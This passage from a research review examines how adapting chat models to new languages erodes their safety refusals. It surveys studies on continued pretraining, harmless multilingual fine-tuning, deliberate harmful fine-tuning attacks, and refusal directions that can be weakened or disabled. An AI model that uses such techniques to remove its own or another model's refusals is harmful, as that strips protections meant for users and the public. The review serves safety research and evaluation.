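| Maths, Qwen3 14B | 83 | 83 | 68 | 81 |

In the two older models, training on raw text weakened instruction-following, and adding new tokens made it no worse. In every model, the new tokens lowered maths scores by about 15 points, on top of any loss from the text. Extending the vocabulary can therefore damage a model's behaviour in English, even though the new tokens are not English.

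Restoring the turn markers improved instruction-following only when combined with blending. In Llama 3.1, restoring the markers alone left the score at 34%, blending alone raised it to 39%, and doing both raised it to 47%. In maths, restoring the markers alone raised the score from 33% to 40%, and doing both raised it to 59%. The markers evidently matter, but restoring them cannot fully repair the layers that have changed around them.

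The chat vector worked poorly when added to a Llama 3.1 base model with an extended vocabulary, and the resulting model scored 38% on the English instruction test. Sarasua and colleagues' Basque model had stayed close to the original on their English instruction test, but they had kept the vocabulary unchanged and replayed English text. Either choice could explain the difference, as could the different tests.

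For safety, Yamaguchi and colleagues used translated versions of TruthfulQA and two collections of hateful and harmless sentences, ToxiGen and ImplicitHate. The models did not write replies to the hateful sentences, as they had in Li and Lee's test. The score instead reflects how likely a model is to produce harmless sentences over harmful ones, so higher is better. The averages, in per cent, are:

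| Version | Qwen2.5, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5, ImplicitHate | Llama 3.1, ToxiGen | Llama 3.1, ImplicitHate | Qwen3, ToxiGen | Qwen3, ImplicitHate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 10 |
| Raw text | 14 | 14 | 14 | 15 | 11 | 10 |
| Raw text and new tokens | 20 | 18 | 20 | 19 | 26 | 23 |
| ElChat | 16 | 15 | 15 | 13 | 24 | 22 |
| Chat vector, new tokens | 22 | 20 | 19 | 16 | 29 | 26 |

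Adaptation appeared to make the models safer, and new tokens appeared to help more than new text. On ToxiGen, the version with new tokens scored higher than the version without them for every model and language. The same was true on ImplicitHate except in Amharic, where the two older models scored slightly lower with new tokens.

But the score is a doubtful measure of safety training. The original chat models, with their safety training untouched, have or tie for the lowest scores in the table. ElChat scores lower than the version without repairs, which Yamaguchi and colleagues attribute to blending in weights from the original model. If they are right, the score probably reflects something other than safety training, such as familiarity with the language or the wording of the sentences.

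New tokens also change the measurement, because they divide every test sentence into fewer pieces and the probability of a sentence depends on its pieces. The Qwen3 results are another reason for doubt. Qwen3's ToxiGen score rose by 15 points with new tokens, but the models with new tokens became worse at several ordinary tasks in Bengali and Telugu, which Qwen3 already supported. It is hard to believe that they understood these languages less well but had become much better at avoiding hate speech in them.

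TruthfulQA scores are weak evidence on whether expanding the vocabulary helps or hurts. New tokens raised Qwen2.5's average from 53% to 56% and Qwen3's from 70% to 72%. Llama's scores varied too much between languages to interpret.

The study therefore isolates the effect of new tokens on sentence probabilities and on some English skills. No study appears to isolate their effect on refusals, in English or in the target language. Testing this would take little work, because Yamaguchi and colleagues have released their adapted models. Someone could send the same harmful requests to each original chat model, its version trained on raw text, and its version with new tokens.

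### Where the weights change

Knowing which parts of a network change during continued pretraining could help explain what happens to refusals. *Disentangling Continued Pre-Training* (Tran, Tran and colleagues, 2026) compared models before and after language adaptation across several language families, scripts and architectures. The attention modules changed more than the feed-forward modules, and replacing the adapted attention components substantially reduced performance.

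Tran and colleagues also found that the layers that interface with text adjusted to the new language, while a "semantic hub" kept the ability to solve tasks. When they swapped half of the parameters between a base model and its adapted version, performance fell by only 0.3%.

Other work partly supports this. *Modeling Bilingual Learning Through LLM Training* (2026) trained language models on English and then on German or Finnish. In the transformer layers, the models' representations of English sentences stayed similar to their earlier ones, with similarity scores between 0.76 and 0.87, where 1 means the same direction. In the input layer, similarity fell to about zero and then slightly below it.

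*Adapting Large Language Models to Low-Resource Tibetan* (2025) likewise found the largest changes in the input and output layers. The next largest were in the feed-forward weights of the middle and later layers, not in attention. However, the study measured the total change in each matrix, so large matrices tend to rank high even if each weight changes only a little.

Changes to a network's middle layers can also do damage, even if those layers change less than the outer ones. *Specializing Without Forgetting* (2026) took a model after continued pretraining and gradually returned one group of layers at a time to its original weights. Undoing the changes to the middle layers helped most on Belebele, a multilingual reading test, where keeping them lowered the score by 7.69 points.

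None of this work shows that refusals survive. A model could keep its ability to solve tasks but lose its tendency to refuse them, and refusing may depend on weights outside the hub. ElChat's experiments changed only four of the layers between input and output, but with new tokens, Llama 3.1's English instruction-following still fell from 73% to 34%. Freezing the other layers didn't protect that behaviour, so it may not protect refusals either.

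Attention changes most, but this doesn't show that refusals are lost mainly through attention. Llama 2 Chat became about equally toxic whether Li and Lee froze its attention or its feed-forward modules. Researchers could test the question directly by swapping groups of layers between an adapted chat model and its parent, as Tran and colleagues did with base models, and counting the refusals after each swap.

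## Harmless instruction data in nine languages and in Newari

Developers who want an assistant in a new language usually tune it on requests and answers in that language. Nearly all the requests are harmless, so the data contains many examples of answering and almost none of refusing. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, showed that such data can weaken refusals even when the data is in English.

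Researchers tuned Llama 2 Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo for one pass over Alpaca or Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions. They then sent each model 330 requests for content that Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 scored the replies from 1 to 5, with 5 the most harmful. After training on Alpaca, the share of replies scored 5 rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 Chat and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. After training on Dolly, it rose to 12.1% for Llama 2 Chat and 23.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Training on deliberately harmful examples weakened safety far more, but a well-meaning developer can leave those examples out.

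The effect has persisted since 2023. In tests published with *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for measuring and repairing such losses, 15 of 16 chat models refused less after one pass of harmless tuning. The loss depended on the model and the data, and the largest was 64.5 percentage points.

Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training, or that training it to be helpful might conflict with refusing. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, found some support for forgetting. They tuned Llama 3.2 1B on the questions from Alpaca and Dolly, once with the original answers and once with the model's own. Training on its own answers did much less damage, so most of the loss of safety seems to come from unfamiliar material rather than from the training process itself. The Basque instruction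 data, whose answers were written by Llama 3 models, likewise did little damage to Llama 3.1's English refusals.

If unfamiliar answers do the most damage, answers in a language that the model has never learned should be close to the worst case.

### A Llama 3 model tuned on Newari

Upadhayay and Behzadan (2025), in *Tongue-Tied*, claim that learning a new language is enough to break a model's safety training, even when the data is harmless. They chose Newari, a language spoken by a small population in Nepal. Preliminary tests had indicated that their model, a Llama 3 chat model, did not recognise it. They translated Alpaca's 52,000 examples into Newari with Google Translate, then tuned the model on them with LoRA for three passes. They trained a second model the same way, except that a tenth of the data was translation exercises between English and Newari.

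They sent both models the harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, in English and in Newari. They translated the Newari replies into English, and GPT-4o labelled each reply as unsafe, safe or neutral. The figures are out of 100.

| Training data | Language of the request | Unsafe | Safe | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newari | English | 32 | 61 | 7 |
| Newari | Newari | 44 | 53 | 3 |
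| Newari with translation pairs | English | 44 | 55 | 1 |
| Newari with translation pairs | Newari | 49 | 48 | 3 |

These are bad scores for a Llama 3 chat model. The similar Llama 3.1 gave safe answers to 94 of 100 harmful English requests in Sarasua and colleagues' test, so the Newari-tuned model probably refuses fewer such requests than the original model did. But the reported tables don't include results for the original, so the size of the drop is unknown.

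They also include no model tuned on the original English Alpaca, which is the bigger problem for the claim. Suppose the untouched model would have given 3 unsafe answers in English. If tuning on English Alpaca raised that to 30, the choice of Newari would account for only 2 of the 29 extra unsafe answers. If it raised the count to 8, Newari would account for 24 of them. The first case is hard to rule out because Qi and colleagues found that tuning on English Alpaca alone made both of their models less safe.

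The 44 unsafe answers in Newari could also have occurred because the model's safety training never transferred to that language. The results of Oppong and colleagues in four African languages make this plausible.

The comparison between the two tuned models is better controlled, since both learned Newari. With translation pairs, unsafe answers to English requests rose from 32 to 44 out of 100. Upadhayay and Behzadan report this rise as statistically significant, though a simple test on two samples of that size gives a borderline result. Neutral replies fell from 7 to 1, which accounts for about half of the rise, and a fall in safe replies accounts for the rest. The unsafe English answers also became more harmful, with scores from a second automatic judge rising from 3.62 to 5.98, while scores for the unsafe Newari answers hardly changed. The translation exercises may have preserved the model's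 ability in English, so that it gave clearer answers, including harmful ones.

Upadhayay and Behzadan also examined the models with the logit lens, which converts each layer's internal state into the word pieces the model would predict if it stopped there. On 51 "how to" questions in Newari, Newari word pieces became likely only from about the 25th of 32 layers. English word pieces were more likely in those late layers when the reply was safe. They conclude that English acts as an anchor for safety. Yet the model with translation pairs gave English word pieces a higher probability than the other model and was less safe, with 47 unsafe replies out of 51 against 36. Refusing could also be what makes English word pieces more likely, because a model about to refuse will probably draw on phrases it learned in English.

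### Six models and nine languages

In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) included both missing controls, though for other languages. They tested every model before tuning and also tuned a copy of each on English.

The researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 harmless English examples in the style of Dolly, then checked by hand that none touched on a safety topic. They also used Gemini to translate the examples into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. With the English original, this gave nine versions of nearly the same data, so differences between the tuned models should come mostly from the language.

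The six chat models were the 1- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the 1- and 3-billion versions of Llama 3.2, and the 0.6- and 4-billion versions of Qwen3. Hawkins and colleagues tuned each one in nine languages, with three random seeds, for one pass over the data and for three, producing 324 models. They tuned another 27 with a gentler training setting, and the six originals brought the total to 357. They report that the models already supported all nine languages, so the experiment does not test what happens when a model learns a new language. It also involves no continued pretraining.

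For the safety test, they used SORRY-Bench's 440 harmful English prompts, which cover 44 topics. Native speakers reviewed machine translations of all of them and rewrote the faulty ones. Each tuned model answered the prompts in English and in the language of its training data, and an automatic judge decided whether it had complied. Compliance is not always dangerous, because some of the topics concern unqualified medical, legal or financial advice. Fraser and colleagues, who used the same prompts, describe a reply that technically fulfilled a request for hate speech but was essentially harmless.

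The results after one pass vary widely:

- Gemma 3 1B became much more compliant in every language except Irish, both on English prompts and on prompts in the tuning language.
- Gemma 3 4B hardly changed when tuned in English. Tuned in Portuguese, it complied with four times as many harmful Portuguese prompts as before.
- Llama 3.2 3B complied more often with English prompts after tuning in any of the nine languages, but in the tuning language itself only after English, Hindi, Portuguese and Spanish.
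- Qwen3 0.6B complied less often in every language except Chinese.

The Gemma 3 4B result matters most for testing because, on English prompts, the versions tuned in other languages generally complied less often than the original. A developer who tuned the model in Portuguese and ran only the standard English test could easily have concluded that it was as safe as before.

### How much of the damage comes from the language

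Hawkins and colleagues report exact rates for the three smallest models. These rates also show the effect of the training setting. LoRA multiplies its changes to the weights by a fixed ratio, which was 8 in the main experiment and 2 in the gentler one. The table gives the percentage of harmful prompts each model complied with, averaged over three seeds.

| Model | Tuned in | English prompts, before | Ratio 2 | Ratio 8 | Tuning-language prompts, before | Ratio 2 | Ratio 8 |
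|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 | 44.1 | 65.5 | – | – | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 | 36.8 | 72.0 | 17.7 | 42.5 | 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 | 44.8 | 76.8 | 16.6 | 43.3 | 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 | 35.0 | 38.4 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 | 42.1 | 49.5 | 13.2 | 25.9 | 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 | 43.0 | 50.5 | 23.0 | 25.3 | 13.7 |
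| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 | 66.8 | 69.8 | – | – | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 | 68.6 | 72.5 | 65.7 | 47.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 | 46.0 | 36.5 | 42.3 | 12.6 | 4.8 |

In Gemma 3 1B, most of the damage would have happened without a change of language. At the main setting, Hindi data raised compliance with English prompts by 46.6 points, and English data by 35.3. At the gentler setting, Hindi and English did about equal damage, and Portuguese did less than either.

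In Llama 3.2 1B, English data raised compliance by 3.9 points, compared with 15.0 for Portuguese and 16.0 for Hindi, and the same pattern appears at the gentler setting. In Fraser and colleagues' most extreme case, five training runs that differed only in their random seed gave scores between 73% and 82%, so the one-point gap between Hindi and Portuguese is not meaningful. Random variation is unlikely to explain the 12-point gap between Hindi and English, since each figure is an average of three runs.

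Hindi and Portuguese are not typical of the languages tested, though. Hawkins and colleagues picked them for the comparison because, in Gemma 3 1B, Hindi had produced the highest compliance on English prompts and Portuguese the highest on prompts in the tuning language.

The pattern in the small Llama also does not hold in a larger one. Hawkins and colleagues tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B on English and on Hindi at the gentler setting. Llama 3.1 8B complied more often with English prompts after either kind of tuning, but English data raised its compliance more than Hindi data did. Of the models they tested, this one is closest to the Llama 3 that Upadhayay and Behzadan tuned on Newari. If Newari had acted like Hindi, an English-tuned control would have been less safe than the Newari model. The comparison is loose because Newari is much less familiar to Llama than Hindi, but it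 counts against assuming that the new language caused the damage.

The main setting has a high effective learning rate of 0.0004 (the learning rate multiplied by the LoRA ratio), which is 20 times the rate Qi and colleagues used to train all the weights of Llama 2 Chat. Hawkins and colleagues chose this setting so that 1,000 examples would be enough to change the models, and they note that LoRA tolerates higher rates than full training. Qi and colleagues had found that higher rates generally did more damage, and in Gemma 3 1B the rise from English data was two and a half times as large at the main setting as at the gentler one.

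Developers may still choose high learning rates. *DataRx* (2026) compares two rates, one ten times the other, on three chat models and seven tasks. The higher rate usually gave better task accuracy, which is what most developers measure. The lower rate did not reliably preserve safety either, because Mistral, the model with the weakest safety training of the three, still became much less safe.

The number of training passes also affects the result. Hawkins and colleagues concentrate on one pass because the effects were sharpest there, although three passes seldom changed compliance with English prompts much. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, tuned Llama and Qwen models on English tasks for five passes. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two passes and rarer later. By the end, their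 two 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as they had been at the start. Task accuracy was also usually highest at the end, so developers would probably release that version. Fraser and colleagues did not see this recovery in the smaller Llama or in Mistral 7B, so developers cannot rely on it.

### Prompts in the tuning language

Hawkins and colleagues describe non-English tuning as an amplifier. In two thirds of cases, compliance in the tuning language rose by a larger factor than compliance in English did after English tuning. But the factor depends on the starting rate, and most of the models complied less often in other languages before tuning. In Gemma 3 1B, Hindi tuning raised compliance in Hindi from 16.6% to 42.0%, a factor of 2.5. English tuning raised compliance in English from 30.2% to 65.5%, a smaller factor of 2.2 but a larger rise by about ten percentage points. The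 fourfold rise in Gemma 3 4B is large, but it also started from a low rate.

Some of those low starting rates probably reflect poor comprehension, as in Basque, and Hawkins and colleagues say the models may simply have been improving in these languages. The rises on English prompts are therefore better evidence of erosion.

The pattern across languages fits this explanation in the smallest Gemma and Llama models. In both, compliance in the tuning language rose by a larger factor when that language had more text online, with rank correlations of 0.70 and 0.84, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly. A very small model may be able to give usable instructions in Spanish but not in Irish. The correlations were weaker and not statistically significant in the other four models.

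Irish is a poor test in any case. Native speakers checked a tenth of the training examples and found that 17% of the Irish ones were inaccurate, compared with at most 2% in any other language. The judging adds more error, because a translation model turned each reply to a non-English prompt into English before the judge saw it. In samples of 100 replies per language, the translation kept the meaning at least 91% of the time in six languages, but only 74% in Irish and Tagalog. Hawkins and colleagues argue that a rough translation is usually enough to tell whether a model complied, which seems reasonable for fluent replies but less so for garbled ones.

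Before tuning, Qwen3 0.6B rarely refused harmful English prompts, complying with 83.2% of them. After Hindi tuning, it complied with 36.5% in English and 4.8% in Hindi. Its compliance with harmless requests also fell, so it had probably become worse at answering any request rather than safer. When Hawkins and colleagues trained models for five passes, compliance often dropped to zero, which they also attributed to collapse.

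A different judge could have produced the opposite result. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions, after which it answered many harmful prompts with a single letter. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, labelled many of these replies unsafe. The SORRY-Bench judge measures whether a reply fulfils the request, so it gives a good score to a model too broken to answer.

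### General ability

To check whether a model that keeps its general ability also keeps its refusals, Hawkins and colleagues gave every model TinyMMLU, a shortened version of the MMLU exam. The relationship between exam scores and compliance with harmful English prompts differed from model to model. Among the versions of Gemma 3 1B, those with higher scores complied more often, and Llama 3.2 3B showed a weaker form of the same pattern. In Llama 3.2 1B, compliance rose while scores fell. In the other three models, compliance generally fell while scores rose or stayed level.

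A model's MMLU score is therefore not a consistent sign across models of weakened safety training. This may be because MMLU tests whether a model knows the right answer. A model needs much the same knowledge to explain a crime as to decline to explain it, so tuning can change whether it declines without changing what it knows.

A general increase in helpfulness does not explain the results either. After tuning, Gemma 3 1B complied with far more harmful requests but about the same share of harmless ones, while Llama 3.2 3B complied with more harmful requests and fewer harmless ones. After one pass, all the models predicted ordinary English text slightly better than before, so a developer who checked only their fluency would not have noticed that they had become more willing to comply with harmful requests.

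### Small shifts and large shifts inside the models

Hawkins and colleagues then asked whether the models that had changed most internally were also the ones that had lost most refusals. Like Oppong and colleagues, they measured how differently a model represents harmful and harmless prompts. They took 44 harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench and 44 harmless ones from another test, all in English, and recorded the model's internal state at the last token of each prompt. For a layer ℓ with internal state *h*, the safety direction is the difference between the two averages:

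$$v_\ell = \text{mean}_{\text{harmful}}(h_\ell) - \text{mean}_{\text{harmless}}(h_\ell)$$

Subtracting the original model's direction from the tuned model's gives the shift:

$$\Delta v_\ell = v_\ell^{\text{tuned}} - v_\ell^{\text{original}}$$

In an invented example with only two numbers, a direction that is (3, 1) before tuning and (2, 3) afterwards has shifted by (−1, 2), a length of about 2.2. Real directions contain many more numbers, so Hawkins and colleagues reduced the shifts to two dimensions before measuring their length. They used a layer about 80% of the way through each network, where tuned and original models tended to differ most.

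In both Llama models, the smallest shifts came with the largest increases in compliance, and refusals were more frequent where shifts were larger. This is the opposite of what one would expect. In Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 4B, small shifts came with extra refusals, and larger shifts came with a return towards the original refusal rate. The two remaining models showed no consistent relationship.

English tuning produced the largest shift in five of the six models, yet it often changed compliance the least. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that English data reorganises a model thoroughly but preserves its ability to refuse. They think data in other languages moves the model a shorter distance, into a region where its response to English prompts is uncertain. Llama models then tend to comply, while the larger Gemma and Qwen models tend to refuse.

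This account fits the pattern, but the experiment does not test it directly. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, so the safety direction may partly capture differences in style. All the prompts were in English, which could by itself explain why English tuning produced the largest shifts. A more direct test would be to undo the shift in a tuned model and see whether its refusals return.

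Distance may also be the wrong measure. When Hawkins and colleagues plotted the models' internal states, the English-tuned versions were consistently separate from the others, while those tuned in related languages such as Spanish and Portuguese were often close together. English data may change a model's internal states a lot without making it more compliant.

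## A Turkish model that kept its refusals, and harmful fine-tuning across languages

Tuning a model on harmless instructions in another language does not always weaken its refusals. An open-source developer tuned Llama 3.1 8B on Turkish instructions and released the result as Defne. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) sent Defne MultiJail's 315 prompts in six languages, using a machine translation for Turkish. The table gives the violation rates they report, meaning the percentage of answers that were harmful, for Defne and the original chat model.

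| Model | English | Italian | Chinese | Bengali | Arabic | Turkish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original chat version | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 9.5 | 0.3 | not reported |
| Turkish version | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 7.4 | 0.3 | 2.9 |

Each prompt accounts for 0.3 points. If both rows come from the same prompts, the Turkish version gave about seven fewer harmful answers in Bengali and its count differed by at most three in the other four languages, so the results show no sign of erosion.

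Poppi and colleagues describe the starting point only as Llama 3.1. It was probably the chat version, because a base model tuned only on harmless instructions would probably have refused far less often, as the instruction-tuned Llama-eus did.

The Turkish score is harder to interpret because there is no earlier score to compare it with. The original model might have given harmful answers to 1% of the Turkish prompts or to 10%. The developer also used instruction tuning, so the result does not show what continued pretraining on raw Turkish text would have done.

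The percentages are low partly because Poppi and colleagues counted an answer as harmful only if two automatic judges both classified it as harmful. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested the original Llama 3.1 8B on MultiJail with GPT-4o as the only judge, and found harmful answers to 14.6% of the English prompts and 49.5% of the Bengali ones. The Turkish model may therefore be much less safe than 2.9% suggests. The comparison between the two rows is more reliable than the percentages in either row alone.

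### Harmful training in one language

Most of the Poppi paper is about deliberate attacks. The researchers trained Qwen2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests and harmful answers, in one language at a time. Refusals became weaker in every language they tested, whichever language they had used for training. These are the percentages of harmful answers from Qwen2 before and after training in English:

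| Qwen2 7B | English | Italian | Chinese | Bengali | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.0 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 3.4 |
| After harmful training in English | 50.8 | 50.2 | 48.6 | 40.0 | 42.5 |

Llama 3.1 behaved similarly. After harmful training in English, it gave harmful answers to 58.4% of prompts in Italian, 57.4% in Bengali and 55.2% in Arabic.

The models still worked after the training. On a multilingual version of MMLU, Qwen2's score rose slightly in English and Chinese but fell from 50.5 to 42.0 in Bengali. Poppi and colleagues say that the models kept their multilingual ability, but the Bengali result suggests they overstate this a little.

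The damage was not always worst in the training language. After harmful fine-tuning in Chinese, Qwen2 gave more harmful answers in English than in Chinese. This might be because the automatic judges miss more harmful answers in Chinese, or because the fine-tuning affected English refusals more.

A developer who collects instructions in several languages should therefore check the data in every language for harmful examples, because a few in a language nobody on the team reads could weaken the model's refusals in English too.

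### Weights that languages share

Poppi and colleagues think the damage spreads because refusals in different languages depend on many of the same weights. For each language, they estimated which fifth of the weights contributed most to the loss of refusals, then measured how much these sets overlapped. Two sets chosen at random would share 20% of their weights. For a stricter baseline, they also measured the overlap with the weights that mattered most for harmless instructions in the training language.

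| Model and language of harmful training | Overlap with the sets for four other languages | Overlap with the set for harmless instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2, English | 61.5–90.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen2, Italian | 54.3–83.4% | 36.1% |
| Qwen2, Chinese | 50.4–84.6% | 36.9% |
| Llama 3.1, English | 98.9% | 49.5% |
| Llama 3.1, French | 67.2–69.3% | 52.7% |
| Llama 3.1, Hindi | 66.7–71.2% | 50.8% |

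Every overlap between languages is above the harmless baseline, although for Llama trained in French or Hindi the margin is only about 15 to 20 points. In Qwen2, the sets for all five languages shared between 40.7% and 45.8% of their weights, whereas five random sets would share 0.16%.

Some of the extra overlap may come from shared subject matter rather than refusal, because the sets for different languages came from translations of the same harmful material, while the harmless instructions were about other subjects. Comparing harmless instructions in two languages as a baseline would show whether refusals overlap unusually strongly, or whether these models share most of their skills across languages.

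The Turkish model provides a more direct test. Poppi and colleagues attacked it without Turkish data, using only what they had learned from attacks on the original Llama in other languages. Harmful answers in Turkish rose from 2.9% to 19.4%, so the model's Turkish refusals must have depended partly on weights it also used in other languages. The rise also shows that the model could write harmful answers in Turkish, so poor comprehension cannot fully explain its low rate of harmful answers before the attack.

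When the researchers kept these shared weights fixed and repeated the harmful fine-tuning, the damage occurred through other weights instead. Protecting only the shared weights during language adaptation might therefore not preserve a model's refusals.

Miao and colleagues instead looked for shared machinery by tracing connections between neurons that activate together when a model refuses. Models gave fewer harmful answers in languages that shared more of these connections with English. Disabling the shared connections in Llama 3.1 8B raised the rate of harmful answers in languages other than English from 31.4% to 52.7%, while disabling the same number of random connections made almost no difference. In Qwen3 8B, the rate rose from 32.5% to 91.7%.

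The size of that effect is doubtful, because disabling all the refusal connections in Qwen3, shared or not, raised harmful answers to only 82.7%. Still, the contrast with random connections supports the general claim. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) also identifies neurons that contribute to refusals in both English and languages with less training data.

### One refusal direction in many languages

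Other researchers study the model's activations instead of its weights. Activations are the numbers a model computes while it reads a prompt. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of thousands of numbers, like the coordinates of a point in space. A direction is a particular way of moving that point, such as raising one number a lot and lowering another a little.

Researchers find a refusal direction in the same way as Hawkins and colleagues found their safety direction, from the difference between average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and then rescale it to length 1. If *h* is the list of activations for a request and *r* is the rescaled direction, the strength of the refusal signal is:

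$$s = r \cdot h = \sum_i r_i h_i$$

Strengthening this direction inside the model makes it refuse more, and weakening the direction makes it refuse less. The direction therefore affects refusals rather than just accompanying them.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, tested whether a refusal direction found in one language works in others. They used 14 languages and called a language safety-aligned if the model already refused reliably in it. Weakening the English direction greatly reduced refusals in all of these languages. Directions from German, Chinese and Thai worked just as well, although the three languages have different scripts and belong to different families.

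Strengthening the direction also worked across languages. Strengthening the English direction stopped Gemma 2 9B from complying with any harmful requests in most languages. The exception was Yoruba, where compliance fell only from 58% to 28%.

A shared direction does not guarantee that safety training in English will work in other languages. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, found that preference training in English alone did not make models safe across 12 European languages, even for the kinds of harm covered in training. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports that refusal is largely independent of language in models that keep safety and language identity fairly separate internally, but less so in other models. Languages share the most in the middle layers.

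### Poor refusals in languages a model barely knows

A model can use the same refusal direction in two languages and still refuse far less often in one of them. The invented example below represents each request with two numbers instead of thousands.

| | Average for harmless requests | Average for harmful requests | Difference | Refusal signal for harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | (1, 1) | (7, 9) | (6, 8) | 11.4 |
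| Target language | (2, 1) | (3.5, 3) | (1.5, 2) | 4.5 |

Both differences point in the same direction, and scaling either one to length 1 gives (0.6, 0.8). But the difference in the target language is only a quarter as long. If the model refuses whenever the signal is above 6, it will refuse the average harmful request in English but answer the same request in the target language.

Wang and colleagues found something similar. The directions were roughly parallel across languages, but the models separated harmful from harmless requests less clearly outside English. On a standard measure of separation, where higher is better, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.50 in English, 0.22 in German and 0.24 in Thai.

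But separation cannot be the whole explanation. Llama's separation score was higher in Yoruba (0.32) than in German, yet it complied with 82.9% of harmful requests in Yoruba and only 3.5% in German.

Of the 14 languages, only Yoruba had very few resources. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, the separation score, and the percentage not refused after Ivanova strengthened the English direction.

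| Language | Not refused | Separation | Not refused, English direction strengthened |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 0.356 | – |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 0.169 | 1% |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 0.085 | – |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 0.046 | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 0.065 | 43% |

Belarusian, a close relative of Russian, behaved much like English. In Bashkir and Tajik, strengthening the English direction restored only about half of the refusals. Directions that Ivanova derived from those two languages did not work reliably in any language, including their own, possibly because the model hardly ever refuses in them and so there is no clean refusal direction to measure.

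At the layer used for English, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, but it matched better much deeper in the network. The model may therefore have a refusal signal for Bashkir that appears in later layers. Ivanova tested only one model, so this may be specific to Qwen2.5.

The high figures for Bashkir and Tajik also need some caution because they include incoherent replies as well as harmful ones. Even in Belarusian, about 24% of replies were not refusals but only 16% were harmful, and the gap could be larger in languages the model knows less well.

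Strengthening the refusal direction is also only a partial fix, because it moves both harmless and harmful requests towards refusal. It cannot help a model that has trouble telling them apart.

The results for African languages from Oppong and colleagues look less compatible with a universal direction, since most of their languages retained under 10% of the English refusal signal. Their measure depends on both angle and length:

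$$\text{share retained} = \frac{\text{length of target-language difference}}{\text{length of English difference}} \times \cos(\text{angle between them})$$

In the invented example, the angle is zero and the share retained is 25%. For Swahili in Llama, the share retained was about 27%, but the cosine was only 0.46. The Swahili difference was therefore about 59% as long as the English one and pointed only partly the same way. For Hausa in Llama, the cosine was close to zero, so the Hausa and English differences were nearly perpendicular.

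This does not contradict Wang and colleagues, who limited their claim to languages in which models already refuse reliably. The measurements for African languages also come from a single middle layer. In Bashkir, the match with English appeared only in later layers, so a low score at one layer does not prove that the signal is missing from the whole network.

Researchers disagree about why harmful requests often fail to trigger refusals in languages that models handle poorly. Wang and colleagues mainly blame poor separation between harmful and harmless requests, while Aziz and colleagues found that models often make the distinction but don't act on it. Either problem could occur in a model with a single refusal mechanism for all languages, which harmful requests would trigger easily in English but often fail to trigger in Twi or Bashkir.

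### Why harmful data is a poor guide to ordinary text

The 50-point increases in harmful answers are not a good forecast for language adaptation, because every example in harmful training teaches the model to comply where it used to refuse. If languages share a mechanism for refusing, all of these examples change it in the same direction, and the effect appears in every language.

Raw text in a new language contains no requests to comply with or refuse, so any change in refusals is a side effect, and it could be large, small or an improvement. Training OLMo 2 7B on raw text lowered its English safety by 5.4 points on average. The harmless instruction data that Hawkins and colleagues used increased refusals in some cases and reduced them in others.

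This doesn't make ordinary data safe. In the overlap figures, between 36% and 53% of the weights that mattered for harmless instructions also mattered for harmful ones, well above the 20% expected by chance, so ordinary training can easily change weights that refusals depend on.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can do more damage than Poppi and colleagues caused on purpose, so their results are not an upper limit on the damage a well-meaning developer might do. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tuned several models on small sets of harmless English data, and harmful answers rose to as much as 85.7%, though on a different test from the one Poppi and colleagues used.

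Guo and colleagues used the logit lens to look inside one of the models. The signal for refusing still grew through the middle and later layers, but the signal for complying now grew earlier and became stronger. The model was still able to refuse, but something near the output had shifted the balance toward complying, which would explain why a few safety examples were enough to bring the refusals back.

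Du, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, found a related change in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2. When they tuned the models on reasoning problems and ordinary dialogue, the refusal direction itself gradually drifted from its original orientation. It drifted fastest early in training, and a lot in the layers near the output. Limiting the drift reduced the loss of safety, so it was probably part of the cause.

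Both experiments suggest that ordinary training can weaken refusals without removing the model's internal representation of harm, though neither involved a new language. A developer who checked only whether that representation survived might miss the weakened refusals.

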